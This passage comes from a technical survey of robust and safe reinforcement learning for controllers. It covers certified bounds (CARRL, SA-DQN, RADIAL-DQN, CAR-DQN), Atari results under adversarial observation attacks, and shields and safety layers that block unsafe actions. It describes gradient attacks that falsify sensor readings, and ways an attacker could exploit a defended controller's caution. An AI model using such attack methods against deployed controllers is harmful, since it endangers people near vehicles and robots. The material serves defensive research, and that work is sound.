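3. The lowest possible score combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which gives 5 + 0 − 0.5 = 4.5. The highest combines the highest h₁ with the lowest h₂, which gives 5 + 1 − 0 = 6.

These bounds happen to be exact, but the last step treats the two neurons as independent, which can make the range too wide. Another network might compute the same score as 0.5 · h₁ − 0.25 · h₂, where both neurons output x. Each neuron then lies between 18 and 24, and the method gives a range from 0.5 · 18 − 0.25 · 24 = 3 to 0.5 · 24 − 0.25 · 18 = 7.5. The true range is still 4.5 to 6, because x can't be 18 and 24 at once. Interval bounds always contain the true range, but over many layers they can become too wide to be useful.

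Fast-Lin, a method from 2018, tracks how each neuron depends on the input by replacing every ReLU with one straight line above it and one below. When a neuron's input is certain to be positive, both lines are exact, so Fast-Lin finds the correct range for the second network, 4.5–6. When the sign is uncertain, the lower line goes below zero, although the neuron's output can't. This widens the range for the first network to 4.17–6.33, which is slightly worse than the interval method's range. Finding the exact range for an arbitrary network is NP-complete, so it takes too long for most robots to do at every step.

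### CARRL: the highest lower bound

Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added such bounds to DQNs that were already trained. The paper extends CARRL, a method they first presented in 2019. At each step, CARRL computes a lower bound on every action's Q-value over all states within ε of the reading, and takes the action with the highest lower bound.

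At a reading of 21 m, the lower bound is 4.5 for keeping speed and 5 for braking, so the car brakes. If the true gap is 18 m, this is the right decision, and an ordinary DQN would not have made it. If the true gap is 24 m, the car brakes needlessly, since keeping speed would have scored 6.

In this example, CARRL moves the switching point from 20 m to 23 m. The car then always brakes when the true gap is below 20 m, as long as the sensor error stays within the bound. But it also brakes between 20 and 23 m even when the sensor is accurate, and an attacker can make it brake at gaps of almost 26 m.

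With more inputs, CARRL does more than add a fixed margin, because the Q-values also reflect how other vehicles or people move. Everett and colleagues compared it with a simpler precaution, which treats a pedestrian as large enough to fill every position they might occupy. In their examples, the simpler precaution gave lower Q-values than CARRL's bounds did, so it was more cautious.

CARRL also reports how much worse the chosen action could be than the best action in the unknown true state. This loss is at most the highest upper bound on any action's Q-value minus the lower bound on the chosen action's Q-value. For the car, this limit is 6 − 5 = 1, and braking loses exactly 1 when the true gap is 24 m.

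The guarantee applies to the network's scores, which the theory assumes are the true optimal Q-values. If the scores might be wrong by up to α, the limit on the loss grows by 2α. Allowing for such errors lowers every action's bound by the same amount, so it doesn't change which action CARRL picks. CARRL therefore protects against incorrect observations, but not against a network whose scores misrepresent how dangerous an action is.

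The guarantee also requires every sensor error to stay within ε. Many sensors have errors that follow a bell curve, with no firm maximum, and for these Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε to two standard deviations, which covers about 95% of readings. But if errors are independent, a controller that takes 100 readings has a more than 99% chance of getting at least one outside the bound.

### CARRL in collision avoidance, cartpole and Pong

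In the main test, a simulated robot moved at 1 m/s towards a goal while another agent, representing a pedestrian, walked straight to its own goal. The robot chose among 11 changes of heading, up to 30 degrees either way. The attacker could falsify only the other agent's position, and chose it with a gradient step designed to make an ordinary DQN take its worst action. Everett and colleagues averaged 100 trials for each setting, across five random seeds.

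The ordinary DQN collided much more often as the attack grew stronger, and CARRL collided less often as its ε increased. Everett and colleagues report these collision results as curves, without exact figures. Reward recovered as ε rose to about 0.1 m and dropped sharply above about 0.2 m. At an ε of 2 m, the robot ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal. The researchers attribute part of this to the robot entering situations not seen in training, where the network's scores are unreliable.

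The reward in this test was 1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, a trip is worth attempting whenever the chance of a collision is below 80%. A worst-case Q-value computed from these rewards reflects the same tolerance for collisions, so collisions probably fell in large part because a collision also ends the robot's chance of reaching the goal.

In cartpole, a controller keeps a pole upright on a moving cart for up to 200 steps. An attack with an ε of 0.075 cut the ordinary DQN's average from 200 steps to 105, and CARRL with an ε of 0.1 restored it to 200. In Pong, the attacker made the ball appear up to seven pixels lower on the screen. CARRL checked every possible true position of the ball, so it needed no approximate bounds. It scored best when its ε roughly matched the attacker's.

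The extra computation is small for networks of this size. In the collision test, a decision took 1.85 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 0.30 milliseconds for the plain DQN. When ε was below 0.1, a slower method with tighter bounds chose the same action as the fast, looser bounds more than 99% of the time.

All these attacks targeted how the ordinary DQN chooses actions. An attacker who knew about CARRL could instead exploit its caution, for example by making a car brake repeatedly in fast traffic, but the tests don't cover this.

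### Training the top action to stay the same

Bounds are of little use if tiny changes in the input greatly change a network's Q-values. In later tests, no decision by ordinary Atari DQNs could be guaranteed when each pixel could change by up to one brightness level (ε = 1/255). SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN change the training loss to reduce this sensitivity.

SA-DQN, the design of Zhang and colleagues, adds a penalty for each sampled state s. If a* is the network's top action at s, the penalty is

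max( largest value of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ], −c ),

where the largest value is taken over every false state ŝ within ε and every other action a, and c is a small positive number. At a gap of 21 m, the car's top action is to keep speed. The false reading that most favours braking is 18 m, where braking leads by 0.5, so the penalty is 0.5. Training pushes the penalty down until the top action leads by at least c at every reading within the bound.

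The penalty can't make the car's action robust to errors at every distance. At 21 m it trains the network to keep speed for all readings from 18 to 24 m, and at 19 m it trains the network to brake for all readings from 16 to 22 m, so the two conflict between 18 and 22 m. As long as the car needs both actions, there will be a switching point between them, and an error can push the reading across it. The penalty can only move that point or remove other, accidental switching points. It also makes whichever action the network already rates highest harder for errors to change, even if that action is dangerous.

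RADIAL-DQN, which Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020), gives more weight to costly mistakes. For an action a and each alternative y, its penalty multiplies two numbers:

- the amount by which a outscores y at the true state, or zero if it doesn't
- the overlap between their ranges, which is the upper bound of y minus the lower bound of a, plus a margin of half the first number (or zero if this total is negative).

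At 21 m, keeping speed outscores braking by 0.25, and the overlap is 5 − 4.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, so the penalty is about 0.16. At 20.1 m, an error can easily change the action, but the scores differ by only 0.025, so the penalty is about 0.02. A small penalty makes sense if the Q-values account fully for danger, because confusing two equally good actions does no harm. But a fast, risky action and a slow, safe one can have nearly equal Q-values, and then the penalty does little to stop an attacker from swapping them.

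The two methods also differ in how they find the worst false state. SA-DQN can use a gradient search, which may miss it, or relaxed bounds similar to Fast-Lin's. RADIAL-DQN uses interval bounds, which take less computation. On the same hardware, Oikarinen and colleagues needed 17 hours to train RADIAL-DQN, including ordinary training beforehand, compared with 35 hours for SA-DQN.

### When the best ordinary policy is also the most robust

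Zhang and colleagues showed that there may be no policy that is best in every state when an attacker can falsify observations. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that this problem disappears if the attacker can only use false states that have the same best action as the true one. The policy with the highest ordinary reward is then also the best under attack.

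This almost follows from the restriction, since under it a controller that acts correctly on the false state also acts correctly for the true one. The result therefore depends on how many states the restriction rules out. They show that a state is affected only if it lies within about ε of a tie between the best actions or of a jump in the Q-values, and argue that such states are rare. They estimate that the affected share shrinks like ε^d, where d is the number of inputs.

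That estimate applies to isolated ties. When Q-values vary smoothly, ties form a boundary between states where different actions are best. The band around that boundary shrinks only in proportion to ε. For the car, the band runs from 17 to 23 m, which includes the gaps where a wrong braking decision is most likely.

In Atari games their assumption is much more plausible. Changing each pixel by one brightness level doesn't move anything on the screen, so it almost never changes the best action. An agent can be robust and still have good ordinary performance if the false observation contains enough information to identify the best action, but the two goals conflict if it doesn't, as with a distance reading that could mean either 18 or 24 m.

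In the second part of the paper, Li and colleagues ask why an ordinary DQN is so fragile if the best policy is robust. DQN training reduces the average error in the Bellman equation over sampled transitions, but this average can be small even when errors are large in narrow bands. Suppose the car's network is accurate except in a band 1 cm wide in every metre, where it greatly overestimates the value of keeping speed. It would be wrong at only 1% of readings, but an attacker who can shift the reading by 3 m could always reach one of those bands. Li and colleagues construct a decision problem in which Q-values can be as accurate as desired on average, but an attacker can still cause a mistake from almost every state. If the largest error is small, only states near a point where the best action changes remain vulnerable. This largest error is the "infinity measurement error" of the title, named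 after the infinity norm.

Their algorithm, CAR-DQN, tries to reduce the largest error. For each stored transition, it finds the false state ŝ within ε that maximises

| r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(ŝ, a) |,

and it gives transitions with larger errors more weight. If the target for keeping speed at 21 m is 5.25, the largest error is 0.75, at readings of 18 and 24 m. Training therefore pulls the scores at nearby readings towards each other. For a pixel change without meaning this removes a defect, but for a distance it also blurs a real difference.

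The experiments suggest that searching for the worst false state matters more than weighting transitions unequally. When Li and colleagues kept the search but weighted all transitions equally, the score under attack was 1,316 in BankHeist and 36,760 in RoadRunner, compared with 1,357 and 48,230 for the full method. With ordinary training on average error, the scores were 27 and 0.

### Atari scores under attack

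The original SA-DQN scores from 2020 are now mainly of historical interest. Under an attack with ε = 1/255, SA-DQN scored 30 in Freeway and about 1,230 in BankHeist. A DQN trained with attacks on half of its frames scored 0 and 9 in the same games. This was early evidence that simply adding false observations to the training data did not work for DQNs.

Li and colleagues later compared the methods under the same conditions, with 50 episodes per result. They used the SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN agents that their developers had released, and trained CAR-DQN themselves. Training used an ε of 1/255 for all three, and the attack took ten gradient steps per frame.

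| Game and attack | DQN | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN | CAR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, no attack | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Pong, 1/255 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Pong, 5/255 | −20.8 | −19.6 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway, no attack | 33.9 | 30.0 | 33.1 | 33.2 |
| Freeway, 1/255 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 33.2 |
| Freeway, 5/255 | 0.0 | 27.7 | 29.0 | 27.6 |
| BankHeist, no attack | 1,317 | 1,236 | 1,342 | 1,350 |
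| BankHeist, 1/255 | 22 | 1,232 | 1,342 | 1,348 |
| BankHeist, 5/255 | 0 | 1,030 | 1,093 | 1,191 |
| RoadRunner, no attack | 41,492 | 46,372 | 46,224 | 49,398 |
| RoadRunner, 1/255 | 0 | 44,960 | 45,990 | 49,456 |
| RoadRunner, 5/255 | 0 | 3,074 | 23,248 | 15,592 |

At the strength used in training, all three methods almost eliminated the damage, with little or no loss of natural performance. This is a much better tradeoff than the constrained robots got from training under attack, though the errors here were tiny and the games didn't measure safety. The methods differed more at five times that strength, where CAR-DQN did best in BankHeist but RADIAL-DQN kept more of its score in RoadRunner.

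The type of attack still mattered. In Pong at 5/255, RADIAL-DQN scored 21 under the attack in the table but 4.9 under another, while CAR-DQN scored 21 under both.

### What the guarantees cover

For hardened DQNs, the usual certificate is the action certification rate, the share of decisions that provably stay the same under every false observation within ε. With the 3 m error, the car's decision at 24 m would count because it would choose to keep its speed at every reading from 21 to 27 m, but its decision at 21 m would not count.

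A certified decision is stable but may still be wrong. If the network's chosen action is to accelerate towards a stopped lorry, the certificate guarantees only that small errors won't change that action. The rate also applies only to the frames on which researchers computed it, so it doesn't guarantee stability in new situations. For this reason, Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the common term "certified defense".

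A guarantee for a whole episode is possible when every decision in it has a certificate, because the attacker then can't change anything that happens. Zhang and colleagues obtained this for SA-DQN in Pong. They consider a certified total reward impossible in most tasks, since a single changed action can lead to states nobody has analysed. The certification rate also depends on the test. Three papers give SA-DQN's rate in RoadRunner as 47.5%, 60.2% and 81.9%.

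Oikarinen and colleagues propose a more informative check, the greedy worst-case reward. At each step, it uses the bounds to list the actions that an attacker might be able to cause and takes the one with the lowest Q-value. In RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN scored 45,770 on this check and SA-DQN scored 0, although both did well under an actual attack. SA-DQN's zero may partly reflect loose bounds, which list actions that no real attack could cause. The check can also overestimate the worst-case reward, because the action with the lowest Q-value does not always begin the worst sequence of actions. In a small Freeway experiment, it matched an exhaustive search at three attack strengths but overestimated the worst-case reward in 3 of 40 episodes at two others.

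Neither kind of certificate measures collisions, but *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025), a driving study without certificates, did. It left a trained DQN unchanged and cleaned its observations in three ways, by adding random noise, by reconstructing them with a second network and by removing minor patterns of variation. The DQN acted on the average of the three results. On a simulated motorway, a gradient attack raised the collision rate from 3% to 50%, and the cleaning brought it down to 9%. In a merging task, the rate rose from 1% to 69% and fell back to 2%. However, the attack did not take the cleaning into account, and one that did might do far more damage.

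### Changes outside the bound

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, argues that this kind of training protects agents against a narrow class of changes but leaves them exposed to more ordinary ones. Korkmaz compared an ordinary double DQN with versions trained using SA-DQN and RADIAL, altering Atari screens in ways that require no knowledge of the network, such as changing brightness and contrast, blurring the image, rotating it by a degree or two, or shifting it by a pixel or two.

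In BankHeist, shifting the image by one pixel in each direction lowered all three agents' scores by at least 98.9%, and rotating it by 1.4 degrees lowered them by at least 99.2%. This is strong evidence that hardening agents against small pixel changes doesn't protect them against small camera movements.

Korkmaz also concludes that the hardened agents are less robust than ordinary ones, but the evidence is mixed. Blurring reduced the ordinary agent's BankHeist score by 98.3% but the SA-DQN agent's by only 0.3%. These fixed settings came from earlier tests on ordinary agents, so they may make the hardened agents look more robust than they are. Runs that varied the size of each change support Korkmaz's conclusion more strongly. In one of these, raising the brightness by about 3 to 20 levels made a hardened agent's score collapse and hardly affected the ordinary agent's. Korkmaz argues that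 because attacks mostly add fine detail to an image, training against them makes an agent more sensitive to broad changes.

Oikarinen and colleagues had already acknowledged that their method covers only changes bounded by a norm, and they suggest extending it to brightness and contrast. The results don't contradict any certificate, because shifting the image by one pixel can turn a black pixel white, a change far larger than 1/255. But a user who hears that a controller is "certified robust" might well expect it to keep working when the camera is slightly tilted.

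The worst-case approach can cover such changes if designers describe them in advance. CARRL's defense against a displaced ball in Pong covered possible positions of the ball instead of small changes to every pixel. Korkmaz's image changes are less directly relevant to controllers that take distances and speeds as input. A constant offset in a distance sensor is still an error within ε, but a sensor that confuses two vehicles could produce an error much larger than ε.

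### Worst-case bounds on cost

CARRL protects the expected reward, so it can still choose a dangerous action when the reward is high enough. If braking scored 4 instead of 5, the lower bound for keeping speed at a reading of 21 m would still be 4.5, so CARRL would keep speed even though the true gap might be 18 m.

The same bounds could enforce a safety limit if the controller had a second network that estimated cost. Everett and colleagues already define an upper bound on a network's output, computed in the same way as the lower one. A controller could use it as follows:

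1. For each action, compute the upper bound of the cost estimate over all states within ε of the reading.
2. Remove every action whose upper bound exceeds the limit.
3. Among the remaining actions, take the one whose Q-value has the highest lower bound.

For example, suppose the estimated cost of keeping speed falls linearly from 0.3 at a gap of 18 m to 0 at 24 m, the estimated cost of braking is 0, and the limit is 0.2. At a reading of 21 m, the estimate for keeping speed is 0.15, so an ordinary action mask would allow it. The upper bound is 0.3, the estimate at 18 m, so the worst-case mask blocks it and the car brakes, however much reward keeping speed would bring. Since the true gap lies between 18 and 24 m, the estimated cost at the true gap can't exceed the upper bound.

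This would address the weakness in SafeDQN's veto, which failed because it evaluated safety only at the false observation. It would not make the cost network accurate, and if the network's estimate is far too low, an upper bound on that estimate offers no protection. Loose bounds could also rule out every action. The controller would then need a fallback, such as taking the action with the lowest upper bound, and could no longer guarantee staying within the limit.

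A cost network trained on accurate observations underestimates the cost of an action when an attack lasts more than one step, because its estimates reflect a controller that sees the true state from the next step onwards. TCRL's worst-case cost network does account for continuing attacks, but TCRL uses it to train a PPO policy, not to block a DQN's actions while the system runs.

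## Shields and safety layers that block unsafe actions

A shield restricts a learned controller to actions that satisfy an explicit safety rule. Engineers write the rule and a rough model of the system, and an algorithm uses them to work out which actions satisfy the rule in each situation. The controller then chooses among those actions. By contrast, a controller that blocks actions using a learned cost estimate is only as safe as that estimate. All the methods below assume accurate observations.

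### Building a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain the construction with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A controller opens and closes the inlet valve and has to learn how to save energy. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in every second, and up to 1 litre flows out every second whether it is open or not. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. Building the shield takes four steps:

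1. Engineers write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "in the next step". A program translates it into an automaton, which follows events one by one and enters an error state as soon as they break the rule.
2. Engineers also write an abstract model, a second automaton that specifies which readings can follow each action. The tank's model covers water levels and flows but not energy use. It can be coarse, but it must include everything the real tank might do.
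3. An algorithm combines the two into a game. In each round the environment picks any reading that the model permits, and then the controller picks an action. The algorithm finds the winning region, which contains the states from which the controller can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does.
4. In each state, the shield allows only the actions that are certain to lead to another state in the winning region.

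The tank's game has 602 states, and building the shield took less than a second. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds with the highest inflow and no outflow would bring the level to 100. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it at 3 could empty the tank. A check that looked only one second ahead would allow opening at 97 litres, and the tank might then overflow before the valve could close again.

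The winning region is the finite-state counterpart of the robust invariant sets that control engineers compute for continuous systems. Every state in it has at least one allowed action, so a safe action is always available. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some system that fits the model could then break the rule whatever the controller did afterwards. A coarser model leads to more blocking because more systems fit it.

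The proofs hold only while the real system behaves as the model allows. If a leak makes the level fall faster than the model permits, this counts as a win for the controller in the game, because the model was wrong. In the published construction, the shield allows every action from that point on. A practical version would need an alarm or a fixed emergency action for this case.

### Masking, correction and what a Q-learner should store

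A shield can act before the controller chooses an action (pre-shielding) or after (post-shielding), in the terms used by Koenighofer (2024) in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In pre-shielding, the shield masks unsafe actions, and a DQN takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value. In post-shielding, the controller chooses freely, and the shield replaces the choice if it is unsafe. Post-shielding also works with a finished controller that cannot use a mask, but the replacement may be an arbitrary safe action. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the controller submit a ranking of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. If a DQN ranks all its actions by Q-value, pre-shielding and post-shielding select the same action.

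When a shield overrides a DQN's action, the replay buffer should record the action that was executed. Suppose the DQN chooses to keep its speed and the shield brakes instead. Braking produced the reward and the next state, so if the buffer recorded keeping speed, the network would learn that keeping speed is worth as much as braking. Q-learning can learn from any executed action, regardless of what selected it. The Bellman target should also take its maximum over allowed actions only, as in Deep Constrained Q-learning, because no stored transition will correct the Q-value of a blocked action.

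It is less clear how the agent should learn from a rejected action. Alshiekh and colleagues consider giving it a penalty or the same reward as the action that replaced it. Neither option guarantees that the final policy will avoid unsafe actions without the shield, so the shield has to stay on after training. In a grid world with a moving opponent, their tabular Q-learner found the best path only when it ranked three actions and received no penalties. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) benchmarks several such choices, including learning from the safe action, adding a penalty, and doing both.

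The controller may also need the shield's internal state as an input. The tank's shield tracks how recently the valve moved, and the best action at a given water level can depend on that. With the shield's state included, the shielded problem is also a Markov decision process, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes also converges here.

In *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) corrected unsafe actions in simulated driving. Their agent uses a discrete version of the actor-critic algorithm SAC, which estimates a Q-value for each of five manoeuvres. A planner predicts where the chosen manoeuvre would take the car, and a checking module orders the car to slow down if it would come too close to another vehicle. The replay buffer stores the manoeuvre that the car actually carried out.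 They report considerably fewer safety violations with no loss of traffic efficiency. The safety guarantee is much weaker than one obtained by solving a game, because the module assumes that other vehicles hold their speed and does not check whether slowing down is safe.

### Shielded DQNs

Alshiekh and colleagues tested two DQNs, one of which steered a small simulated car around a block by choosing among eight headings. The only information the shield needed was which walls were within 60 pixels of the car, and the shield took two seconds to build. The unshielded DQN was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster.

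The other DQN played the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine collects divers. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early without divers. The score was about the same as without a shield, and the agent never broke either rule. The DQN saw only the screen, but the shield read the depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the simulator.

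These results are useful because they come from DQNs, unlike most evidence on shields. But both tasks are simple, and neither included a disturbance outside the shield's model.

### The safety layer for continuous actions

A shield can check every action only if there are finitely many. For continuous actions, such as motor forces, *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) adds a safety layer that moves the controller's action to the nearest one that satisfies an estimated constraint.

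The layer works with a measured quantity z, such as a temperature, that must stay at or below a limit C. A small neural network g predicts how strongly each part of the action a affects it:

z(s′) ≈ z(s) + g(s) · a.

The prediction is linear in the action, although g can depend on the state in complicated ways. Dalal and colleagues trained g beforehand on 1,000 episodes of random actions. If the controller proposes action a₀, the layer computes

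λ = max(0, [z(s) + g(s) · a₀ − C] / [g(s) · g(s)]),

and carries out a₀ − λ · g(s). Here λ is a Lagrange multiplier that the layer calculates afresh at every step.

Suppose a room is at 24 °C, the limit is 25 °C, and two heaters raise the temperature by 2 and 1 degrees per unit of power. The controller proposes powers of 1 and 0.5, which would bring the room to 26.5 °C. The excess is 1.5 and g · g is 2² + 1² = 5, so λ is 1.5 / 5 = 0.3. The corrected powers are 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, which bring the room to exactly 25 °C.

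When there are several limits, the layer computes a λ for each and applies only the largest correction. This is exact if at most one limit requires a correction at a time. Two limits may require corrections at once in a corner between two walls, but Dalal and colleagues report that corners caused no problems.

The safety layer was added to DDPG and tested on four tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the boundary. Over ten training runs per task, the agents with the layer never violated a constraint. DDPG with a penalty near the boundary violated constraints many times at all six penalty distances tested. In the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the layer learned to reach the target, because every crash sent the others back to the start.

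The experiments recorded zero constraint violations, but the method does not guarantee this result. The layer predicts only one step ahead, so Dalal and colleagues set the limits slightly inside the real boundary to allow for momentum. When they generated training data by repeating one random action throughout each episode, the network's predictions became more accurate, but the layer unexpectedly protected the agent less well.

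A DQN can predict z for every action, remove those that would exceed the limit, and take the action with the highest Q-value among the rest. Projection doesn't suit it because the nearest safe point usually isn't one of its discrete actions. For example, there may be no action between braking and keeping speed. Dalal and colleagues note that discrete actions are easier to handle, since a classifier trained on old data can remove the unsafe ones. The prediction need not be linear, and the controller can check any number of limits at once. Filtering also picks the safe action with the highest estimated value, whereas projection picks the one closest to the original proposal. However, with few actions, all of them may fail the check.

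Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *safe-control-gym*, got more mixed results when they added the safety layer to PPO. They compared this combination with two methods that start from a model of the physics. GP-MPC plans several steps ahead and uses data to correct its model. The other filters actions with a control barrier function, which is non-negative in safe states, and allows only actions that don't make the function decrease too fast. In cartpole, all three eventually satisfied the constraints about equally well, but PPO with the safety layer needed far more training data. Plain PPO did not match the two model-based methods.

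In a harder test, a simulated drone had to follow a path that lay partly outside the permitted region. GP-MPC followed the path less accurately but stayed inside the region. PPO with the safety layer had fewer violations than a simpler planner with an inaccurate model, but did not eliminate them. One likely reason is that the layer looks only one step ahead, and a drone moving quickly towards a boundary can't stop in that time. The suite can also add disturbances, but the published disturbance tests did not include the safety layer.

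### Shields that allow some risk

On a slippery road, every action may carry some chance of an accident, so a shield that allowed only actions certain to be safe could block all of them. Probabilistic shields limit risk instead. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines the risk of an action as the probability of eventually breaking the safety rule if the controller takes that action now and the safest available actions afterwards. The shield allows every action whose risk is at or below a threshold. If there are none, it allows the least risky action.

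The threshold does not limit the risk of the whole trip. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, to keep the calculation manageable, such shields ignore the risk the controller has already taken. Suppose the threshold is 5% and a car passes 20 junctions, each with a shortcut that has a 5% chance of a crash. The shield allows every shortcut, and a car that takes all of them has a 64% chance of crashing.

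According to *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), no probabilistic shield, even one that keeps a record of past risk, can both guarantee the overall limit and allow every safe policy. For example, suppose the wind carries a drone to the north or south side of a building with equal probability. Each side has a shortcut with a 20% chance of a crash and a detour with none, and the overall limit is 10%. A policy that uses only one of the shortcuts has a 10% chance of a crash, which meets the limit, but a policy that uses both has a 20% chance. When the drone arrives on the north side, the shield has no information about what the drone would have done on the south side. It must either allow both shortcuts, which lets the drone exceed the limit, or block one, which rules out a safe policy.

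### Robust shielding

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids this dilemma by making the agent commit in advance to how it will divide its risk. The shield also doesn't need exact transition probabilities, which engineers rarely have.

For each state and action, the algorithm samples many transitions and computes a range for the probability of each next state. If an action led to no crashes in 20 samples, the point estimate of its crash probability is zero, but a 95% confidence interval extends to about 17%. With 2,000 crash-free samples, it extends to about 0.2%. A model has many such probabilities, so each range must be wider than this to give 95% confidence that all of them are correct.

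The result is a robust Markov decision process, in which every action has a set of possible transition probabilities. An imagined adversary picks the worst member of the set at each step. The adversary represents whatever the data leave uncertain, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. The guarantee would therefore also cover wind or wear that changes the probabilities during an episode, as long as they stay within the sets.

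The algorithm then computes β(s), an upper limit on the probability of breaking the rule from state s if the agent acts as safely as it can. In a state where the rule is already broken, β is 1. Elsewhere it satisfies

β(s) ≥ minimum over actions of the worst-case expected value of β(s′).

If β at the starting state exceeds the permitted violation probability p, the algorithm can't build a shield. Otherwise the agent starts with a violation budget y equal to p. At each step, it chooses an action and assigns a new budget v(s′) to every possible next state, subject to two conditions:

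- v(s′) is at least β(s′)
- the worst-case expected value of v(s′) is at most y.

In the example, the drone starts with a budget of 10%. It can assign 20% to the north side and nothing to the south, which averages 10%, and then use the northern shortcut. It could also do the reverse, but it can't assign 20% to both sides.

If the data show only that the chance of arriving on the north side is between 40% and 60%, the adversary picks 60%. A northern budget of 20% would then average 12%, which is too much, so the drone can assign at most 16.7%. With that budget, it can take the shortcut with probability 5/6 each time it arrives there. A plain DQN, which never randomises, would have to take the detour every time.

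The shield is sound because breaking the rule requires a budget of 1 and the worst-case expected budget never rises, so the probability of breaking the rule can't exceed p. Chow and colleagues' safe DQN uses a similar allowance, but its networks have to estimate the costs. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the limit holds for every policy that obeys the shield, whatever the adversary does, and that the agent always has an allowed choice.

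They also prove that the shield isn't needlessly strict. If β is exact, the best reward under the shield equals the best reward of any policy that is safe for all the probabilities in the sets. If β is wrong by up to e, the loss in reward is at most 2B · e / (e + p − β(start)), where B is the largest possible total reward. With e = 0.001 and p − β(start) = 0.04, this is about 5% of B. The result requires that β(start) is below p and that the full states can be reconstructed from the sequence of states given to the shield. For a real system with unknown probabilities, both results hold only if the sets contain the true probabilities. The loss in reward shrinks as more data narrow the sets.

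### Experiments with estimated probabilities

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained PPO agents on six small simulated tasks, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. They compared their shield with two versions of an earlier probabilistic shield, one built from the true probabilities and the other from point estimates.

The shields built on point estimates often failed to meet the required safety level when they had few or moderately many samples, although their agents often earned high rewards. This happened in Pacman, where the agent had to avoid a ghost for the whole episode with a probability of at least 95%. The robust shields met the required level wherever the algorithm could build them. With few samples they were overly cautious and their agents earned less, but with more data the rewards approached those obtained with the true probabilities. In a slippery version of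 Pacman, the sets from the smallest samples were so wide that the algorithm could not build a shield.

This is good evidence against treating estimated probabilities as exact, but weaker evidence of safety in the ordinary sense, because four of the six tasks allowed the agent to break the rule in half of all episodes. Each success rate was measured over only 15 test episodes, so for the stricter tasks the proof matters more than the measurements.

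The implementation is also stricter than the theory requires because it adds the same margin to β for every possible next state instead of letting the agent choose. The drone would get 10% on each side and could use each shortcut half the time, but it could not save its whole budget for the north. A DQN could use such a shield if it received the remaining budget as an input, but this has not been tested yet.

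### An opponent that can catch the agent

Pranger and Könighofer built TempestPy, a toolkit that adds shields to standard reinforcement learning software, and tested it in two grid worlds with five training runs for each setting. In one, the agent crossed slippery tiles beside lava. PPO with an action mask earned high rewards early and rarely fell in at risk thresholds of both 1% and 0.1%. Ordinary PPO eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training.

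In the other, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by an opponent. The shield treated the opponent as an adversary that could make any move, and allowed only actions with zero risk. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent well, and its reward stayed low.

The opponent followed a fixed patrol route, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the agent would fare against an intelligent pursuer. The shield's guarantee still holds against such a pursuer, provided that the pursuer can make only the moves in the model.

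### Models, computing time and lost reward

Someone has to supply the model, which Alshiekh and colleagues call the main downside of their approach. They argue that this is unavoidable, because without a model the controller cannot identify unsafe actions before trying them. Robust shielding replaces hand-written probabilities with samples, but it needs samples of every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, which in practice requires a simulator. TempestPy generates models automatically for its own grid worlds, but users have to write models of other systems in a specialised language.

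Most of the computation happens before training, and looking up the allowed actions afterwards is fast. The difficulty is the number of states. TempestPy lists every state explicitly, which limits it to small problems. SafeDQN-X observes 20 numbers, and dividing each into ten levels would give 10²⁰ states. Leaving out details that don't affect safety can greatly reduce the number of states. The coins in Pacman have up to 2²⁸ (about 268 million) arrangements for each position of the agent and the ghost, but the shield ignores the coins and needs only 4,624 states. However, the calculation can fail if the model is too crude. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), some versions of the shield calculation ran for two to four minutes and then classified even the starting state as unsafe.

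How much a shield reduces reward depends partly on when it is introduced. In the same study, agents trained with the shield performed better than agents that received it only after training, whose learned strategies often conflicted with it. Unshielded agents with small penalties for violations performed best but broke the safety rule. Larger penalties made them safer but did not guarantee safety.

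A shield can also shift the danger to something its rule doesn't cover. *ShieldNN* (2020) describes a filter that steers a simulated car away from obstacles. Cars trained with the filter hit the kerb more often than cars trained without it.

### Removing the shield after training

A shield prevents mistakes that a controller would otherwise learn from. *ShieldNN* measured the effect by training cars with and without the shield, then testing them over 200 episodes.

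| Obstacles in training | Filter in training | Filter in testing | Obstacle hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
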